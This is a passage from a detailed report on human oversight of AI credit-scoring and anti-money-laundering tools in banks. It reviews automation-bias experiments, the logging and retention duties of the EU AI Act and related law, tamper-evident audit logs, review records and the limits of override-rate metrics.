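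Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey were more pessimistic in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". All the results above are consistent with this if it means that training never eliminates the bias. But training can still help, since many more of the rehearsed students noticed the first missed alarm.

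### Making people think first

Another approach is to intervene when people make a decision. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed the idea from medicine, where checklists and enforced pauses had improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about bias. In their experiment, 199 crowd workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a substitute. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals and explained its suggested substitutes with figures for carbohydrate and flavour.

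Some workers saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. Others saw the suggestion only after making their own choice, waiting 30 seconds, or clicking a button to ask for it. Another group worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Extra step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
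| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |

The extra step raised the catch rate from 8% to 27%, but people without AI got 49% of the same meals right. This is barely visible in the overall figures. They also obscure the fact that the AI alone, at 75%, did better than every group of people who used it, which is awkward for anyone who wants a person in the loop.

A bank would find it easiest to defend a design that makes workers commit to an answer first, because it leaves evidence of independent judgement. In the experiment, though, this design did no better than waiting or clicking. It did add a burden, but a smaller one than people tend to assume. Workers found the system more complex with the extra step (2.95 on a five-point scale, against 2.64), but no more mentally demanding. They also liked and trusted it slightly less, by margins that could be chance. Across the experiment,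 higher trust and liking went with worse performance on the AI's errors, so a satisfaction survey is a poor way to decide which design to keep.

Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who enjoy hard thinking gained more from the extra step. When the AI was wrong, the share of their answers with both the right ingredient and the best substitute rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not a significant change. A bank might therefore see the largest improvement in the officers who were already the most careful. The step would also take time, and the experiment did not estimate what that time would cost. If writing down a first judgement took three minutes, an officer with 30 applications a day would spend an hour and a half on it.

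A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested warnings instead. In it, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases with optional suggestions from ChatGPT, and the suggestions for three cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half, though the true effect could plausibly range from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

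This is encouraging for Tool B, whose drafts a second model could rate in the same way. The physicians received both cues together, so the trial cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. The light also depends on the other models detecting the first model's errors. If they miss an error too, the analyst will see a green light beside a bad draft and will probably check it less carefully than if there were no light.

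### Lenders and recruiters with a biased model

The experiment closest to the credit officer's work comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to lend to or hire. The applicants were members of the public who had earlier played a game about repaying money and done timed sums. The researchers paid the professionals according to how much a chosen borrower had repaid or how many sums a chosen recruit had got right.

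A third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received recommendations from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest received recommendations from a "fair" AI that used neither. Both versions used the LIME method to grade each characteristic with plus and minus signs, so the screen resembled Tool A's. The researchers told participants which version they had, and warned users of the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

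The warning made no visible difference, since participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one. Professionals who decided alone somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against both women and Italians.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that participants showed the opposite of automation bias. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following the recommendation. They freely overrode both versions of the AI, partly to suit their own preferences, but the generic AI still influenced the remaining choices enough to disadvantage women. A high override rate therefore doesn't prove that overseers are correcting the system's faults.

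Thirteen participants joined follow-up interviews and workshops. They saw themselves as representing their employer and did not want to challenge its guidelines. They asked for clearer advice on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the AI's had turned out well.

The participants do the same kind of work as Tool A's overseers, which makes this study more relevant to the bank than any experiment with crowd workers. But a credit officer judges one application at a time and can open a credit file, whereas these professionals had only six characteristics, nothing to check them against, and no training on the system. The study also measured discrimination across many choices, not errors in single cases, so it doesn't provide a catch rate. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable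 in ambiguous cases. Both findings can be true if people add most where they have information that the model lacks.

### Green's argument

A law that relies on people to catch AI errors may do harm if they catch so few. Ben Green argued this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), after examining 41 policy documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

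According to Green, restrictions on solely automated decisions are easy to evade, because any nominal human involvement can satisfy their wording. Giving people discretion does not fix the problem, since they often use it badly. US judges regularly overrode risk scores that favoured release, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Policies that call for meaningful oversight expect reviewers to be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand it and weigh all other relevant factors. Green responds that judges could already disagree, that explanations can increase trust in wrong outputs, and that automation bias persists after training.

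From this he concludes that a rule requiring oversight reassures legislators and the public that a flawed algorithm is safe to use, and moves the blame from the leaders who chose the system to the front-line worker who failed to correct it. Tool A shows how this could happen outside government. The vendor could fix the unstable top reason for applicants with short credit histories, but writing "check the credit file" in the instructions is cheaper. When an officer with a long queue misses a bad reason, the bank can point to the instructions and the officer's training record.

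Green's evidence is mixed. He mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the tool's errors. The crowd workers who judged beer reviews with the AI's help outperformed both the AI and people working alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Combining them tended to improve performance where people were already better than the AI, and to reduce it where the AI was better.

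An officer who catches a quarter of a tool's errors is better than a fully automated refusal only if those corrections outweigh the mistakes the officer adds. A defender of oversight could also argue that Green sets the bar too high, but would have to count both. Suppose Tool A is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. An officer who catches 27% of those errors corrects about 14, but if the same officer wrongly overturns 2% of the 950 sound outputs, that adds 19 new mistakes. Whether the review is worthwhile then depends on which mistakes do more harm, such as refusing a good borrower or lending to someone who cannot repay.

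The experiments give more support to Green's premise, that oversight is unreliable, than to his conclusion, that oversight rules make people more willing to buy bad systems and slower to blame the buyers. None of the experiments measured either effect. The conclusion is about institutions, so it needs evidence from procurement files and court cases.

### Testing the oversight before relying on it

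One reply to Green is to accept his evidence but require proof that oversight works before anyone depends on it. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* opens with the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving car killed in 2018. The car alerted its human driver 0.2 seconds before the collision, after almost 20 minutes of driving itself. The car had a person behind the wheel, as a rule required, but a simple trial would have shown that nobody can take over that quickly. Green similarly proposes requiring a public agency to justify its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and then submit that justification to public review.

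Article 14 of the AI Act requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, but it sets no minimum share of errors that they must catch. The bank could set one itself. It could add Tool A's unaided output as a third result in the training comparison between officers who have only the file and officers who also have Tool A. If officers with Tool A do no better than Tool A alone, the bank should not count their review as protection against Tool A's errors.

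Such a test is hard to run. Nobody knows whether refused applicants would have repaid, because they never received the loan, so the bank has to rely partly on errors it has planted. Officers are also most alert before launch. The radiologists had seen only ten good suggestions before the bad ones began, while an officer may see thousands. A pass before launch is therefore weak evidence of how officers will perform over the following year, and the bank would need to repeat the test to find out.

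### Giving people a job they can do

The other response is to change what overseers are asked to do. A credit officer can hardly answer "Do you agree with an estimate of 31%?" because they can't compute a chance of default by hand. They can answer "Does this income match the payslips?" and "Is there anything in the file that the model did not have?", sometimes better than the model can. After workshops with experts and policymakers, Gaudeul and colleagues similarly recommend systems that let overseers add relevant information instead of only approving or rejecting, and that use those contributions to improve the AI.

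For Tool B, the analyst could mark the oddest payment in the file before the draft appears. If the draft omits that payment, the analyst has a specific reason to reject the draft. The vendor and the bank's model specialists, who can run faithfulness tests, would be responsible, instead of the overseer, for errors that nobody could detect from the file.

Bansal and colleagues tested a design meant to make people think harder about doubtful cases. It explained only the AI's preferred answer when the AI was confident, and also explained the runner-up when it was not. Workers agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve, because those who doubted a recommendation still had to find the right answer themselves.

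## The automatic log: what it must hold and how long it is kept

Experiments on crowd workers and radiologists can only suggest how a bank's own officers and analysts will perform. To find out, the bank has to review past cases and see exactly what the tool showed them. It needs the automatic log for this, the part of the audit trail that the software writes as it runs.

### What Article 12 asks for

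Article 12 of the AI Act requires the vendor to design Tool A so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. Articles 19 and 26(6) require the resulting logs to be kept. Like the other high-risk rules, these articles will apply to Tool A from 2 December 2027.

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the article, lists three purposes for which the log must record events. The first is to identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, such as a refit after which Tool A marks down far more freelancers. The second is to help the provider monitor the system once customers are using it. For example, the vendor might discover that the top reason has become unstable for a growing share of applicants. The third is to let the deployer monitor the system, so that the bank can notice, for example, the same reason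 appearing in 30 consecutive letters.

The article names specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as a camera system that matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. *EU AI Act*, a piece on logging from the German engineering association VDE, lists these fields as the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Because there is no such list for credit scoring, a vendor could log the score, leave out the explanation and argue that it had complied. The bank could reasonably reply that nobody can monitor reasons the system never recorded, but it would do better to specify the fields in the contract.

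A log can meet the legal purpose and still be little help with a complaint. CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, the May 2026 draft European standard on logging, explains what traceability means under Article 12. An authority or the provider must be able to verify from the logs that the system was working like the version placed on the market and within its intended purpose. Tool A could have met both conditions on the day it produced a wrong reason, so a log needs more detail to explain a single refusal.

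### A log entry for Tool A

This entry uses invented values for the applicant whose chance of default Tool A put at 31%.

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Case and time | Application 20417; 10 January 2028, 10:42:07, UTC+1 | Which case is this, and which policies were in force? |
| Input snapshot | Credit history 5 months; card balances €6,200; one missed payment; income €2,900 a month | What data did the model use? |
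| Model version | 4.2, with a fingerprint of the model file | Which model produced the score? |
| Score | 31% | What was the estimate? |
| Explanation as shown | Short credit history +10; high card balances +9; missed payment +7. Under "All inputs": steady income −3 | Which reasons did the tool display, and in what order? |
| Explanation settings | Software version; 2,000 samples; starting value 7151 | Can someone repeat the calculation? |
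| Reference data version | "2025 approved", average 8% | With whom did the tool compare her? |
| Warnings | "History under six months: check top reason" | Did the tool flag a known weakness? |

A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a file's contents. Any change to the file changes the code, so the bank can tell if the vendor has shipped a bug fix under the old version number.

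The log should include the starting value of the random number generator because someone may need it to check an explanation. With only five months of credit history, this applicant is one of those whose top reason can change on a repeat run. A colleague who reruns her case with another starting value may get high card balances as the main reason and wrongly conclude that someone altered the letter.

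A version name such as "2025 approved" helps only while the bank or the vendor still has the model or reference data it refers to. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, recommends unique identifiers for data sets and a run identifier from which a team can reconstruct how it generated a model. The bank should also get the vendor to agree to keep every model and set of reference data available for as long as any log entry cites it.

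Storage cost is a weak argument against any of this. If each entry takes 10 kilobytes, 420 applications a day add up to about one gigabyte over a year of 250 working days.

### A log entry for Tool B

| Field | Example | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and time | Alert 7731; 14 February 2028, 09:15:40, UTC+1 | Which alert is this, and what was on file by then? |
| Prompt | The bank's standing instructions, version 12, and the request, both in full | What did the bank ask the model to do? |
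| Retrieved documents | Payment list of 13 February; invoice 3391, second version; the exact passages sent | What evidence did the model receive? |
| Model version | The AI company's full, dated model name, and the settings | Which model wrote the draft? |
| Output | "Close", with the whole draft before any editing | What did the analyst start from? |

The retrieved documents need the most care. Tool B searches the customer's file and passes the best matches to the language model. Suppose the draft omits an odd payment. If the log holds only file names, nobody can tell whether the model received the relevant page and failed to use it, or whether the search software cut the page off because the text was too long. This matters because the bank's engineers can repair the search software but not the AI company's model.

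The log must store the output itself, because rerunning the case may not reproduce it. The vendor can recompute Tool A's score years later from the model file, the inputs and the settings. But a language model may word its answer differently each time, even with the same prompt, and the AI company may have retired that version by the time someone reviews the case.

### What FINRA suggests

Article 12 probably doesn't cover Tool B, so the nearest official advice on the bank's log comes from FINRA, which oversees US securities brokers. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, suggests that firms monitor prompts, responses and outputs over time. This "may include" storing prompt and output logs for accountability and troubleshooting, and tracking which model version the firm used and when. Debevoise's *FINRA’s 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025), a law firm's analysis, notes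 that the previous year's report was much less specific about such monitoring.

FINRA's list does not mention retrieved documents. A firm will still have the retrieved passages if it stores each prompt exactly as the model received it, but not if it stores only what the employee typed.

The 2027 edition of FINRA's oversight report came out on 7 December 2026. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier (Almazora, 2026, *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*). The new edition singles out AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human involvement, and warns that limited auditability may compound their risks. Its suggested safeguards include detailed activity logs, narrow access to other systems and clear authority to shut an agent down. If the bank let Tool B query company registers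 or write to customers by itself, the log would need an entry for every step, because one prompt and one output would no longer describe what happened.

### Gaps that no one can repair later

If the log stores only the inputs, recomputing the explanation after a complaint may not reproduce the original. Suppose the vendor has since refitted Tool A and the average in the reference data has risen. The applicant's estimate could still be 31%, which would hide the fact that the contributions have changed.

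| | Average | Short credit history | High card balances | Missed payment | Steady income | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logged on the day | 8% | +10 | +9 | +7 | −3 | 31% |
| Recomputed later | 11% | +6 | +10 | +7 | −3 | 31% |

The letter she received gave her short credit history as the main reason, but the bank would now name her card balances. The figures in both rows add up, but only the first row relates to the decision the bank made.

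A link to a live record causes a similar problem. If the log links to the credit file instead of storing a copy, and the credit bureau later removes a missed payment that belonged to someone else, the model's estimate will look inexplicable. The bank also couldn't show that the error came from the bureau.

If a log omits the time zone, a reader can attribute a score to the wrong version of the model. Suppose a model update goes live at 00:30 in Frankfurt on 1 March, and Tool A scores an online application 20 minutes later. A log that uses Coordinated Universal Time will record the score at 23:50 on the last day of February. Anyone who reads that as local time will think the old model produced the score.

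An automatic log can be complete and still reveal little about the person using the tool. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, model versions and errors is not enough where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. For example, Tool A's log shows that "short credit history" appeared on the screen, but the officer's interpretation of it belongs in the record of human review.

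### Who keeps the logs, and for how long

Articles 19 and 26(6) require the vendor and the bank each to keep the logs under its control for a period appropriate to the system's intended purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The bank probably has all the logs if Tool A runs on its own servers, but it may have little more than the letters if the vendor runs the tool as an online service. Neither article requires the vendor to send the bank a copy, so a bank that uses the online service should make sure its contract requires regular exports of the logs.

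Other records have quite different periods.

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of a high-risk system (AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6)) | Provider and deployer | A period suited to the purpose, at least six months |
| Technical documentation (AI Act, Article 18) | Provider | Ten years after the system goes on the market or into service |
| Records of a consumer credit application (Regulation B) | US lender | 25 months after telling the applicant the decision |
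| Business communications (SEC Rule 17a-4) | US broker-dealer | Three years |
| Ledgers and other core accounts (SEC Rule 17a-4) | US broker-dealer | Six years |
| Customer and transaction records (EU anti-money-laundering law) | Bank | Five years after the customer relationship ends |

The AI Act's two retention periods are poorly matched. Nine years after Tool A's launch, an authority could still read how the vendor designed and tested it, but every log of how it processed applicants in its first years might be gone.

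Regulation B covers the application, the recorded information that the lender used to evaluate it, and the statement of reasons. Tool A's inputs and score fit that description, and so, arguably, do the reasons on the officer's screen. The reference data version is a harder case, so a lender could comply with Regulation B and still lose the field that explains the order of the reasons. There is also a gap at the end. An applicant generally has five years to sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and a lender that deletes everything in month 26 may have to defend itself without evidence. (If it knows that an agency is investigating it, it must keep the records until the matter is over.)

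The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule for broker-dealers has no category for prompts and outputs, so how it applies to them depends on their content. When a broker's chatbot sends a customer a message about an investment, the message is a business communication and the firm has to keep it for three years, even though FINRA only makes suggestions about logs. It is less clear how the rule applies to a prompt that an employee types for internal research.

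For Tool B, the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation matters more than the AI Act. From 10 July 2027, banks will have to keep a record of how they assessed a possible suspicion, including the information they considered, even if they decided to report nothing. This covers alerts that an analyst closed based on Tool B's draft. The regulation does not mention language models, but a bank that had deleted the draft would find it hard to show what the analyst considered.

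### A request in month 14

Suppose two companies in Germany use Tool A, the bank and a mobile phone operator that lets customers pay for handsets in instalments. Both refuse the same woman on 10 January 2028. In March 2029, 14 months later, she asks each for an explanation under Article 86, which sets no time limit for such requests.

The operator deleted its log entry after six months, so it can no longer honestly tell her how Tool A reached its result. It still has her application and a copy of its letter, which means it can repeat the reasons in the letter but cannot check them. If it recomputes the reasons on the current version of the tool, it may confidently give her a different main reason.

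It is less obvious whether the operator broke the law, because six months is a minimum and the period must also suit the system's purpose. People often discover the effects of a credit refusal late, for example when another lender asks about it. Where a system could cause irreversible harm, CEN's draft would require logs to be kept until someone can identify and attribute the harm.

*Rijkeboer*, a 2009 case decided under the GDPR's predecessor, also counts against the operator. The city of Rotterdam had kept a resident's basic data for a long time but, after one year, deleted the record of who had received it. The Court of Justice held that such a rule did not strike a fair balance unless longer storage would burden the city excessively. An operator that keeps an application for years but the log for only six months is open to the same objection, although the case concerned recipients of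 data, not explanations.

Under recital 64 of the GDPR, a controller should not retain personal data solely to be able to react to potential requests. The operator could fairly cite this, but it has other reasons to keep the log, such as defending itself against legal claims and checking the tool for errors.

The bank's position is different because Article 26(6) has a second half, which covers financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance. In the European Commission's online text, they must keep the logs "as part of the documentation" they maintain under financial services law. The clause doesn't specify a retention period, so the period depends on that documentation. Germany's Banking Act requires banks to keep the records that supervisors need for at least five years. On that basis, the bank should still have the entry in month 14. It can tell the woman that her short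 credit history was the main reason, and that the comparison was with applicants whom lenders approved in 2025.

The number of years may differ in another member state. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026, requires lenders to document and keep the income and expense information used in a creditworthiness assessment, but it does not specify for how many years.

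Under the clause on logs, banks must still keep the logs, but as part of their regulated files. Banks might misread this as an exemption because, under Article 26(5), a bank's duty to monitor the system is "deemed to be fulfilled" if the bank complies with financial governance rules. The clause on logs has no such wording.

None of this helps if the bank never had the entry. A software vendor is not usually a financial institution, so it may delete its logs after six months if that period suits the tool's purpose. A bank that used the online version and never arranged an export would be no better off in March 2029 than the phone operator.

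### Keeping less without losing the answer

A five-year log of people's incomes, debts and missed payments is attractive to thieves and curious colleagues. The GDPR requires organisations to collect only the personal data they need and keep it only as long as necessary. The AI Act's six-month minimum does not apply where data protection law provides otherwise. Tool B's log is the more intrusive of the two because its prompts also contain the names and payments of people who have never been the bank's customers.

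The bank can limit the personal data in the log, and who sees it, without making the log less useful. It can record the 40 inputs the model used and leave out the rest of the credit file. It can replace the applicant's name with a number and store the key elsewhere. After the first year, it can limit access to the few people who handle complaints. The vendor needs scores, contributions and versions for long-term monitoring, but not names.

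Deleting the inputs early and keeping only the score and the reasons is riskier. The bank could still tell an applicant what the tool displayed, but could no longer check whether the tool was right.

Applicants may also see parts of the log. A customer of the Finnish bank Pankki S who also worked there asked who had looked at his data. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that people can learn from such logs when and why someone consulted their data, but not usually the names of employees who did so on the bank's instructions. The bank using Tool A should therefore identify officers by number in the log, so that it can more easily disclose an entry without naming them.

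### Protecting the log from tampering

The people with the best access to a log are sometimes the ones it could embarrass. An administrator might "correct" an entry after a complaint arrives, perhaps with good intentions. A common defence is to chain the entries together:

fingerprint of entry n = H(contents of entry n, fingerprint of entry n − 1)

H is the function that computes fingerprints. If someone changes entry 500, its fingerprint changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 501. An administrator with full control could recompute every later fingerprint to hide the change, so the bank should send the latest fingerprint to an outside party, such as its auditor, every evening.

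Removing an entry breaks the chain, so the bank can keep the personal data in a separate store. The chained entry then holds only a fingerprint computed from that data and a random number. The random number is needed because someone could otherwise recover an income from its fingerprint by trying every plausible figure. When the retention period ends, the bank deletes the data and the random number, and the chain stays intact.

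A chain cannot reveal an entry that the software failed to write, so the bank has to compare the number of decisions with the number of log entries. If officers decided 420 applications on a day when the log gained 417 entries, three entries are missing.

Since a 2022 amendment, SEC Rule 17a-4 has required US broker-dealers to store electronic records either in a form that nobody can rewrite or erase, or in a system that keeps a time-stamped trail of every change and deletion, from which the firm can recreate the original. A bank could ask its vendor for the second option even where no law requires it.

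### Where the logging standards stand

Two standards will eventually give vendors more guidance. ISO/IEC 24970 covers AI system logging in general, and prEN 18229-1 connects that work to the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, describes a deliberate division of labour in which the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one supplies the mapping to the Act on which a presumption of compliance depends.

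In CEN's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the draft on which national standards bodies voted until February 2026, a log entry consists of a timestamp, a source, an event type, data and a severity level. Its examples of event types include a user's override. Events from normal operation, automated monitoring or human oversight may trigger an entry. The provider would have to justify its choice of events in the technical documentation and specify how the system handles failures, such as a full log memory. For Tool A, the safest response to a full memory is to stop producing scores, because the bank may never be able to explain a score that has no log entry.

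The draft covers explanations in less detail. According to the summary in VDE's *EU AI Act*, logs must mainly capture errors and how the system handled them, along with context such as timestamps and user IDs. A vendor that follows the draft may still have to add the reference data version on its own initiative.

By June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft, as Smith reports, while the European one had only just gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN, still lists the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 as a final draft. The planned publication dates are 30 May 2027 for prEN 18229-1 and 14 June 2027 for the European version of ISO/IEC 24970. If both dates hold, vendors will have about six months to adapt before the high-risk rules apply to credit scoring.

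Until then, a vendor designing Tool A's log has to work from drafts. ISO/IEC 24970 acknowledges in its introduction that developers cannot fully know what is important to log until a system is running, which is a good reason to design the log so that the bank can add fields.

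## Recording and measuring human review

Several laws depend on whether an officer made a decision or merely passed one on. The automatic log cannot show which happened, so the bank needs a record of the officer's own work. It also needs a way to measure whether that work removes errors.

### When a person counts as having decided

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing". Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, a company cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement". The review must be more than "a token gesture", and the reviewer must consider all the relevant data. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft of its guidance, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an ordinary amount look like fraud. A reviewer needs to see the amount, not just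 the fraud score, to recognise the typing error.

The pattern across many cases also matters after the SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). According to an analysis on Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on a finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". But an accurate tool also produces high agreement. If Tool A is right in 95 of 100 cases, an officer who makes no mistakes will agree with it 95% of the time, so the bank has to be able to show how its officers came to agree with the tool.

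A dispute over Uber shows why such evidence matters. News emerged in August 2026 that the Dutch authority had fined the company €824,990,000 after complaints from 171 French drivers. The authority found that Uber had automatically suspended drivers suspected of fraud, and had suspended or permanently removed others because of low customer ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and, in a Reuters report carried by Euronext, denied ever automating a permanent removal. The most direct evidence on that point would be a dated record of who reviewed each removal and what they looked at.

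Under the UK's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This definition took effect on 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). UK lenders may make such decisions more freely than EU lenders, but they must then provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the result.

*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), explains the test. The reviewer should understand the system's logic and limits, take account of the data behind the decision, and have the discretion and authority to change it. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and it must happen in every case, because spot checks leave the unchecked decisions with no human involvement. The ICO tells organisations to record how the person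 was involved and to consider how far the decision relies on profiling, which is hard for a reviewer to challenge. Tool A's score is a profile, so a UK lender would need to take particular care with it.

The ICO's guidance on AI and automated decisions is still a draft. *AdTech 3.0* (ICO, 2026), a report of 13 November, lists it as forthcoming. The ICO's draft impact assessment (2026) mentions evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

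California's test is the easiest to turn into a checklist. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a business that wants to stay outside that definition needs a human reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other information, and has authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. The law firm Wilson Elser gives 1 January 2027 as the effective date. California's privacy statute exempts most of the data banks collect for lending, so these rules would matter more to the bank if it used a similar tool to rank job applicants in California.

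The bank's training records can show that an officer knew how to interpret Tool A, and its lending policy can show that the officer had authority to depart from the score. Only a record of a particular application can show whether the officer examined that application.

### What the review record should hold

None of these laws prescribes a form, but their tests point to five entries.

| Entry | What to write down | Why the legal tests call for it |
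|---|---|---|
| Evidence seen | The documents the officer opened, besides the score | The reviewer must weigh other relevant information |
| Time spent | When the officer opened the case and decided it, and when the letter left | Review must come before the decision takes effect, and a few seconds suggest a token gesture |
| Decision | Tool A's result and the officer's decision, in separate fields | The reviewer must be able to change the outcome |
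| Reason | The fact that settled the case, whether or not the officer agreed with Tool A | The reviewer must analyse the output |
| Escalation | Who else took part, why, and what they decided | Someone with enough authority must decide |

Take the freelance translator whose irregular income Tool A counts against her. The shortest possible review record would be:

> Approved.

A reader cannot even tell what the officer approved. It might have been the loan, against Tool A's advice, or Tool A's advice to refuse the loan. This invented entry leaves no such doubt:

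> **Case.** Application 20533 is for a loan of €28,000. Officer 114 opened it on 18 January 2028 at 10:31 and decided at 10:52. **Tool A.** The tool's estimate was 22%, above the bank's limit of 15%, and its top reason was irregular income (+9). **Evidence seen.** Officer 114 saw the application, the credit file, twelve monthly invoice summaries for 2027 (total €46,800) and the tax assessment for 2026 (€44,100). **Decision.** Officer 114 approved the loan, which differs from Tool A's result. **Reason.** The applicant's income varies by month but is stable by year, and Tool A received only the last three months. **Escalation.** Because the loan exceeds €25,000, Officer 103 also read the invoice summaries, and agreed at 11:20. The bank sent the approval letter at 11:45.

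A colleague can open the same documents and check the sum. The vendor learns that three months of income is too little to assess freelancers, which may be more useful than the correction itself. If the translator later defaults, the bank can see that two officers had a sensible reason to lend to her and that nobody simply clicked through a warning.

The escalation line also covers a gap that Abhishek Sharma, a consultant, describes in *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*. He reports that teams preparing for the AI Act tend to point to an organisation chart when asked for proof of human oversight. He would look instead for a named reviewer, the reviewer's authority, the event that triggers an intervention, the escalation route, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally.

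Time is the easiest of the five entries to collect and the easiest to misread. It is better evidence that a review didn't happen than that a review was thorough. If a refusal is decided in eight seconds, that is good evidence that nobody read the credit file. If it takes 21 minutes, the reviewer may have worked carefully or may have taken a phone call with the case left open.

Busy people copy reasons, and a reader learns almost nothing from 400 entries in a month that read "income and history considered". A drop-down list makes reasons easy to count, but officers may start choosing whichever item is at the top. The bank could combine a short list with one compulsory fact from the file, such as the invoice total. Tool B needs extra care because the language model writes the reasons and the analyst signs them. The bank should keep the analyst's edits and ask for one line in the analyst's own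 words, such as which payment they checked and against which document.

A badly designed record can also discourage the oversight it is meant to document. The ICO's *Human review*, part of a toolkit for data protection audits, asks organisations to log each override and the reasons for it. If a bank asks for reasons only when an officer disagrees with the tool, agreeing is quicker and draws less attention.

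The Dutch Data Protection Authority cites the case of Polish job centres that used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into categories. The staff handbook noted that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned staff not to correct profiles because the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. Staff rarely went against the algorithm. Asking for a short reason in every case takes more time, but it means staff no longer have to explain themselves only when they disagree.

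### Why the override rate misleads

The simplest statistic to calculate from these records is the override rate, the share of cases in which the officer departs from the AI system's output. The Dutch Data Protection Authority recommends tracking it, but only as a starting point for further investigation.

Suppose Tool A gives the wrong result in 50 of 1,000 cases, and two officers each review the same 1,000.

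| | No review | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI errors corrected | 0 | 20 | 5 |
| Sound results wrongly overridden | 0 | 10 | 25 |
| Override rate | 0% | 3% | 3% |
| Catch rate | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Errors left at the end | 50 | 40 | 70 |

Reviewer A's overrides reduce the bank's errors by ten on balance, while reviewer B's increase them by 20. Both override 30 cases, so a manager who looks only at the override rate will think they perform equally well.

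In general:

errors after review = E × (1 − c) + (N − E) × f

Review helps only if c × E is larger than f × (N − E), where N is the number of cases, E the number of AI errors, c the catch rate, and f the share of sound results that the reviewer wrongly overrides. With 50 errors and 950 sound results, the catch rate must be more than 19 times the rate of wrong overrides. It is 38 times as high for A (40% against 1.05%) but less than four times as high for B (10% against 2.6%). This condition is harder to meet with a more accurate tool, because there are fewer errors to catch and more sound results that the reviewer could wrongly override.

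The override rate can also change for reasons unrelated to the reviewer. If the vendor improves Tool A so that it makes only ten errors in 1,000 cases, reviewer A, working as before, will correct about four of them and wrongly override about ten correct outputs. A's override rate will fall from 3% to 1.4%, and a manager might suspect laziness. Setting a minimum override rate would make things worse, because officers would have to invent disagreements to reach it.

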